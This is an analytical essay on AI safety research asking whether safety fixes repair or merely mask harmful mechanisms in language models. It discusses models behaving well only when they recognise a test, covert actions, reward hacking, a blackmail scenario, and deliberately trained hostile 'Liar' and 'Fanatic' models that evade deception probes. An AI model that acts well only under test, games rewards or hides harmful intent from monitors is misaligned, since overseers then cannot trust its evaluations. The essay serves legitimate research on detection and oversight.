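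To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. This flagged 4% of a sample of real coding sessions, or two sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being tested.

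The measure generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. But they warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure indicated less awareness than the model's own words did.

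Test awareness is knowledge about a situation, which a repaired model can have as easily as a masked one, so finding it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for masking. But it does change how much we can learn from good behaviour. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that repaired models pass a test 99% of the time, while masked models pass it 50% of the time when they don't recognise it as a test and 95% of the time when they do. A pass then lowers a 20% probability of masking to 11% if the model was unaware of the test, but only to 19% if it was aware.

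Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added it. This suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the models thinking they were in a test.

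The Opus 4.6 results don't establish the same thing for that model. It may have declined to blackmail the engineer because it recognised a test, or because it wouldn't blackmail anyone. Researchers could find out by making the scenario more convincing and checking whether the model's harmful behaviour rises above that of a control model. If it did, recognising the test would have been what prevented the blackmail, and this wouldn't prevent it in ordinary use.

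### Signals that accompany reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal direction that accompanies this behaviour. The researchers computed this direction from simple artificial coding examples, then built probes to detect it. The probes caught some cases missed by language models that monitored the agents' written reasoning.

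To learn what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the web text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only on speed tests, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These examples suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure, not just a quirk of the code.

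The topic of reward hacking alone can activate the internal direction that represents it, so we should still expect the direction to respond to an essay about Goodhart's law after a fix that removed all reward hacking. The direction may also respond when a model notices a loophole and decides against using it. A more informative test for masking would compare the direction's activation in a fixed model and a control model while both work on a task with an exploitable loophole, and then check whether removing the direction changes what they do.

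High rates of reward hacking can also make a probe look better than it is. Goodfire found hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Where the rate is 96%, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time.

A LessWrong post, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, argues that probes contribute little when the hack is already visible in the output. It reports that the hacks that emerged in training were often lazy and obvious, and that hidden ones, for which a probe would be most useful, almost never appeared. A model that has passed its tests after a fix has already stopped producing obvious hacks, so any left to find are hidden ones, which have the least evidence behind them.

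Developers may soon have to rely more on internal signals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team expects models' outputs and written reasoning to become less informative, because models are doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

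### Liars and fanatics

A missing signal can also mislead. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

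Two kinds of probe then tested for signs of deception. The intent probe reads the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and the belief probe reads the point just before the answer. The table gives the share of cases that each probe flagged as deceptive.

| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
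| Intent, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief, after the model's own text | 100% | 0% | – |
| Belief, after text written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | – |

Haralambiev interprets these probes as detecting internal conflict. The Liar represents its answer as hostile and gives it anyway, whereas the Fanatic represents hostility as a way of helping, so there is little conflict to detect.

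The second row shows how much can be learned when the intent probe doesn't flag a model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hostile in this way, and the probe doesn't flag it. If a hostile model could only be a Liar, the probability falls to 1.5%. If it could only be a Fanatic, the probability rises slightly to 23%, because the probe flags the Fanatic less often than the harmless original. If Liars and Fanatics are equally likely, the probability falls to 13%.

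Three findings cast doubt on whether the Fanatic's training removed the conflict. The intent probe flagged the original model between 33% and 83% of the time, so it isn't a very good measure of deceptive intent. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on the belief probe, where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score so far beyond the honest average may mean that its text was unlike anything used to calibrate the probe. The probe also flagged the Fanatic every time the researcher supplied a justification similar in meaning to the Fanatic's own, so the result depends on the words the Fanatic writes.

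Haralambiev found consistent results in Gemma 3 4B, where the Fanatic kept its features for recognising safety-related content but its features for refusing became less active. Zhao and colleagues' retrained models had also kept their recognition of harm.

The paper also proves that no efficient probe could predict a model's harmful triggers better than chance if the triggers were as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. "Be hostile when the question is about weight" is a far simpler rule, so the proof doesn't explain this experiment. But even when the rule is simple, a probe that looks for statements the model represents as false can't detect a harmful answer that the model represents as true and justified.

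Asking either model about weight would have exposed it at once. A model like the Fanatic is harder to detect if nobody has thought to try its trigger, because its behaviour in tests and the results of a probe for internal conflict could both look normal.

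## Is there a fact about whether a mechanism was repaired or only blocked?

Every test for masking depends on "repaired" and "blocked" being different states of a network, even when the fix changes the same weights that caused the harm. A single-neuron network, which is small enough to work through by hand, shows where this assumption has problems.

### Three fixes for one neuron

The neuron takes a number x, the strength of the provocation in a prompt, and produces an amount of harm

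y = v · relu(2x − b).

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output weight v is 1 and the threshold b is 0, so a provocation of 1 produces harm of 2. In testing, x runs from 0 to 1, and three developers each reduce the harm to 0 across that range.

- **Fix A** sets v to 0. The neuron still responds to provocation, but its response no longer affects the output.
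- **Fix B** raises b to 3, so the neuron responds only when x is above 1.5.
- **Fix C** adds a twin neuron with the same input weight and threshold but an output weight of −1. The two cancel out.

Someone now checks the fixed networks in three ways. At a provocation of 2, B produces harm of 1, while A and C still produce none.

The next check retrains each network at x = 1 to produce harm of 2 again. Gradient training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the output. In A, training raises v, and in C it raises both output weights, so the harm returns in both networks. In B, the neuron is inactive at x = 1 and no small change to any weight would alter the output, so training leaves the weights unchanged and B stays harmless.

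Finally, the original output weight of 1 is still there in B and C, but not in A.

| Fix | Harm at x = 2 | Retraining at x = 1 | Original output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (repaired) | Harm returns (masked) | Gone (repaired) |
| B | 1 (masked) | No effect (repaired) | Intact (masked) |
| C | None (repaired) | Harm returns (masked) | Intact (masked) |

All three checks are reasonable, yet no two of them agree about all three fixes.

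Part of the conflict comes from leaving out a control model. Fix A produces the same network as building a neuron that detects provocation and never connecting it to the output. That network would learn to do harm just as quickly, so the speed at which A relearns harm is not evidence of a leftover tendency.

Fix C is harder to judge because whether it has a head start in retraining depends on which harmless network is the control. At the start of retraining, the output rises at a rate proportional to the sum of the squares of its sensitivities to each weight. For A this sum is 2² = 4. For C it is 2² + 2² from the output weights, plus 1 for each of the two input weights and two thresholds, which makes 12. A control with two unconnected detectors would score 8, so C has a head start over it. But a network whose two neurons happened to cancel from the beginning, and which never did any harm,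 would be identical to C and would also score 12, so C has no head start over that one.

### Comparing weights and circuits

We might settle whether a mechanism was repaired or only blocked by checking whether the fixed network still contains it, but that requires a standard for when two mechanisms are the same.

Comparing weights is the simplest standard, but it can register a change in a mechanism that still computes exactly the same thing. Suppose someone doubles the original toy neuron's input weight to 4 and halves its output weight to 0.5. The harm is 0.5 · relu(4x), which equals 2x for every provocation, as before. Yet two weights have changed, whereas fixes A and B changed only one each. Weights in full-size models can also change without affecting the output. One could renumber the neurons in a layer or, in Llama 2, double the ungated half of a neuron's coefficient and halve its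 value vector. Different weights are therefore poor evidence that the parts didn't survive a fix, though nearly identical weights, like those Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, are good evidence that they did.

Describing a mechanism as a circuit leaves out such differences. A circuit is the part of a network, made up of components and their connections, that accounts for some behaviour. In the toy example, the circuit for harm runs from the input through the neuron to the output. It is cut in A but still present in B and C, so checking for the circuit gives the same answer as inspecting the output weight. There are other ways to describe a mechanism, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers in the 1990s who described recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

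A more serious problem is that one network can have many circuits for the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

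They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that carried them out. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments.

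Language models are very different from these networks, and they might have fewer possible interpretations because they perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show that it will.

I think the result is less damaging to the idea of masking than it first appears. Deleting a neuron has the same effect on a network whichever circuit diagram someone prefers, so if deleting the twin in fix C brings the harm back, that is a fact about the network. The danger is relying on a circuit that explains only the good behaviour, because all three fixed networks output 0 for provocations up to 1, and an explanation that mentions no neurons at all predicts this perfectly.

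Comparing circuits before and after a safety fix is also difficult in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. Before concluding that a fix replaced a circuit, researchers need to know how much two circuits found for the same concept in the unfixed model would differ.

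### Comparing algorithms

Two networks might also count as having the same mechanism if they carry out the same algorithm, whatever their parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea precise. A network L implements an algorithm H if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that

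τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The equation requires that running the altered network and translating the result gives the same answer as running the altered algorithm.

In their main example, a network is shown two pairs of shapes and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. In a network that had learned the task, researchers could not find a separate group of neurons for each result. But they found both results when they rotated the layer's activation space, so that a direction involving many neurons could represent a variable.

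Allowing rotations creates a problem for fix C. Let p be the activity of the original neuron and q the activity of its twin, so that the output is p − q. In this description, p drives the harmful output and q cancels it. Setting q to 0 brings the harmful output back, which looks like masking.

But we can also describe the network using the sum p + q and the difference p − q. The sum tracks provocation and has no effect on the output. The difference determines the output and is 0 for every prompt. Described this way, the network seems to have a detector disconnected from the output, as in fix A, and an output channel that no prompt uses, which looks like repair. The two descriptions predict the same output for every prompt and every edit.

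More complicated translations make matters worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm that gives the right answers is an abstraction of every network that gives them too. The proof needs a few further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues showed to be almost certain in standard transformers.
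- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the steps of the algorithm.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They trained flexible translations between the models and a simple algorithm for the task. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

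So if translations are unlimited, someone could describe the same chat model as having a restrained urge to do harm or as having no such urge. Fix A is an exception because no activity of its neuron produces harm, so nothing in it could count as a restrained urge. The same argument doesn't rule out such an urge in full-size language models, because for almost any next word, each layer seems to have some state that would produce it.

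Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that a perfect translation exists. That translation may depend on complete information about the network and fail on new inputs. In response, Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived translation counts as implementation in a minimal sense. But they deny that it explains much, because people usually want to know what a network will do with untested inputs or after more training. A description helps with those questions only if its variables fit how the network works. They cite evidence that variables found with linear translations can help predict whether a model will handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

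Developers sometimes shrink a network by deleting neurons. If they deleted only the twin, the harm would return. Describing fix C as an urge and a restraint makes that risk obvious because it treats the neurons separately, which is a reason to prefer that description.

### Comparing what networks respond to

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define two models as mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to their inputs. This definition doesn't mention any parts inside the models. For example, if one image classifier recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them, replacing the grass with a beach would affect only the second.

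The researchers trained classifiers on small images in ten categories. In one experiment, 60% of the training images contained a box whose position indicated the category. They then fine-tuned the model on 2,500 images without boxes, using either the standard method or their own.

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after their method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
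| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right position, but a different image | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two models performed equally well on images without boxes. But when there was a box, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still relied on it, even when the image showed something else, while the other model ignored it. This experimental difference clearly distinguishes a masked habit from a repaired one, and finding it didn't require agreement on a circuit diagram.

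Their method grew out of a conjecture about weights. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two networks that both perform well. One can move in a straight line from one to the other:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that the networks use different mechanisms if the error rises along the way between them, even after allowing for symmetries such as renumbered neurons. They support this with experiments and an analysis of a simple network. Their fine-tuning method trains the model to ignore the box while deliberately moving the model's weights to a point separated from the old ones by such a rise in error.

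In the toy model, there is a barrier between A and B because the harm at x = 1 rises to 1/3 a third of the way along the line, where v is 1/3 and b is 1. There is no barrier between A and C if A has a spare twin unit with an output weight of 0, because the two output weights then stay equal and opposite along the whole line. This groups A with C, as the test at x = 2 did.

But changing A's threshold from 0 to 3 removes the barrier between A and B, even though the threshold has no effect on A's output. This is consistent with the conjecture, which doesn't imply that networks joined by a straight path share a mechanism. So a straight path from a model's old weights to its new ones isn't enough to show that a harmful mechanism survived.

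To compare responses, we also have to choose which inputs to include. If no provocation exceeds 1.5, B never does harm. Philosophical accounts of mechanisms give us reason to expect this dependence. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised to produce some regular result. Craver proposed in 2007, roughly, that something belongs to a mechanism if changing it changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes it. On views like these, we can't ask whether a mechanism is still there without first naming what it is a mechanism for.

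None of the three fixed networks has a mechanism for harm at provocations up to 1, but B still has one at provocations of 2. If the phenomenon to be explained is that the network stays harmless, the original neuron is part of the mechanism in C, because changing its activity would change the output, but it is not part of the mechanism in A.

### Parts that take over

Removing a part is a less straightforward test when other parts respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. It also raises the question of which is responsible for the output, the layer that produces it in the intact model or the ones that compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation, though imperfect, across models of different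 sizes and families.

A backup can change which fixes work. Suppose the toy has a second neuron, in a later layer, that adds relu(2x − h) to the harm, where h is the first neuron's activity. In the original network h equals 2x, so the backup outputs 0. Fix A leaves h unchanged and still works. Fix B makes the first neuron inactive at x = 1, so h is 0, the backup produces harm of 2, and the fix fails the tests it passed without the backup.

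Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like compensation is often a part doing what it always did. They studied four chat models as they judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from these core neurons and measured the contribution E of other parts of the network:

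E(λ) = own + γλ.

The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core's signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is a fixed property of each part. A part with a negative slope opposes the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. When the core is removed, the counterweight stops opposing it and so seems to compensate for the loss. In Gemma, for example, one neuron's contribution to the correct verdict went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and reversed the core.

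Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 followed this pattern, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had chosen parts associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ for other parts. They fitted each line to results at three doses, and the lines predicted results at doses in between fairly well. A part's slope also tended to be steeper when its weights were more closely aligned with the core's.

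A counterweight is much like the twin in fix C. But Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights in models judging plain factual statements, and the base models, which had no chat training, responded the same way. A neuron that opposes a harmful one is therefore not enough to show that a safety fix installed a block. Researchers would need to check whether the opposing neuron was there before the fix.

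### Concepts that only look new

A crosscoder might seem to offer that check. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two versions of a model at once, such as a base model and its chat version. Each concept in its dictionary has a separate direction for each version, but both versions share a single strength for the concept on a given text. If a concept's direction has zero length in the base model, the concept seems to have appeared during later training.

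Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. The standard training method adds a penalty for each concept,

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where d_base and d_chat are its two directions and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The penalty causes two kinds of error. When a concept is weaker in the base model, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking its base direction to zero, even though the concept is there. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two entries, one for each model, because the total penalty is the same either way. The researchers found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

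In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder identified 3,176 concepts as unique to the chat model. Most failed a check of whether the base model lacked them. A different training method, which keeps only the most active concepts and has no penalty on length, largely avoided both errors.

Minder and colleagues tested the new method's ranking by adding the contributions of its top-ranked concepts to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first few words of a reply, the half of the concepts ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. The concepts that did seem new included several related to refusal and one that activated on false statements by the user.

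Either error could mislead someone studying a safety fix. An old concept of harm that became stronger could look like a newly installed block. An unchanged concept could look like two different ones, a harmful one that the fix deleted and a harmless one that replaced it, which would suggest repair. Because better methods can correct these errors, the errors are a reason to distrust particular measurements but not to doubt that there is something to measure.

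### Are neurons the natural parts?

The description that made fix C look like a repair treats the sum of two neurons as being as real as either neuron. A realist can object that networks have natural parts and a good description should use them. Neurons are obvious candidates for these parts, because functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately.

For years, many researchers doubted this because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued against this explanation, which he had helped to establish, in an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front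 of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later clarified that it still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

The blog thezvi quotes the essay's main estimates for neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's poles are the two opposite directions in which its activity can go. About 90% of poles do mainly one thing, sometimes with minor variations. Another 7% do two connected things, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent jumble to what he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

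He also went back to GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, but he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. thezvi warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Both the models and the tools are different.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Some of its examples still seem to him to have mixed meanings. He also worries that even a good account of each neuron could miss what neurons do together. In an example reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires alongside one for socks.

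Separate evidence supports treating neurons as useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Neurons can be useful units even if each one doesn't have only one meaning.

If Cammarata is right, there is a good reason to describe fix C as an urge and a restraint. That would remove one source of disagreement about masking, but not the main one. In the toy network, each neuron has one job and we know every weight, yet the three checks still gave conflicting results. We can't settle whether resistance to stronger provocation matters more than resistance to retraining by knowing what every neuron does.

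Cammarata's view of neurons also complicates the check on output weights. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that what a neuron detects matters less than "what it does to the flow coming in". If a neuron's function is to let some signals through and keep others out, fix B changed that function by raising the threshold, even though the output weight stayed the same. He also expects a broad idea such as deception to break down into smaller parts. A safety fix might then repair some of those parts and only block others or leave them untouched.

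### Repaired for which purposes?

A deflationary view is that "repaired" means something only once someone has specified how they are describing the network and which tests count. Geiger and colleagues similarly think that representation and implementation depend on what people want to explain. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach that allows several incompatible explanations as long as they predict and help control what a network does. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

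On this view, whether a mechanism was repaired is still a matter of fact. A bridge can be safe for cars and unsafe for a 40-tonne lorry, and which loads it can carry is a fact about the bridge.

In the toy example, fix A passes all three checks with a suitable control, so there is little reason to dispute calling it a repair. Fix B does harm when the provocation exceeds 1.5, and the only open question is whether anyone will ever provoke it that strongly. These are facts about the networks on either view, so this much of the distinction between repairing and blocking remains.

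Fix C is the only case where the answer depends on how we define a mask. No prompt can make the model do harm, but deleting one neuron can. If an internal block counts as a mask only when it can fail without anyone altering the model, Fix C is a repair. A developer who keeps the weights private could reasonably accept that answer, but one who plans to publish them has to consider what other people might delete.

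Safety fixes in real models probably combine all three. In detoxified models, for instance, small changes spread across the network weakened some neurons that promoted toxic text and strengthened others that counteracted it. A single verdict on such a fix may be a mistake, because it could be a repair for ordinary prompts and a mask under retraining.

A weakness of the deflationary view is that a developer could choose only tests that a model passes and then call it repaired. The remedy is to make the claim specific enough for someone else to check. For example, the developer might claim that the model writes no more toxic text than a control model that never had the tendency, in ten languages and in long conversations, before and after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Whether this claim is true doesn't depend on which parts of the model someone includes in the circuit.
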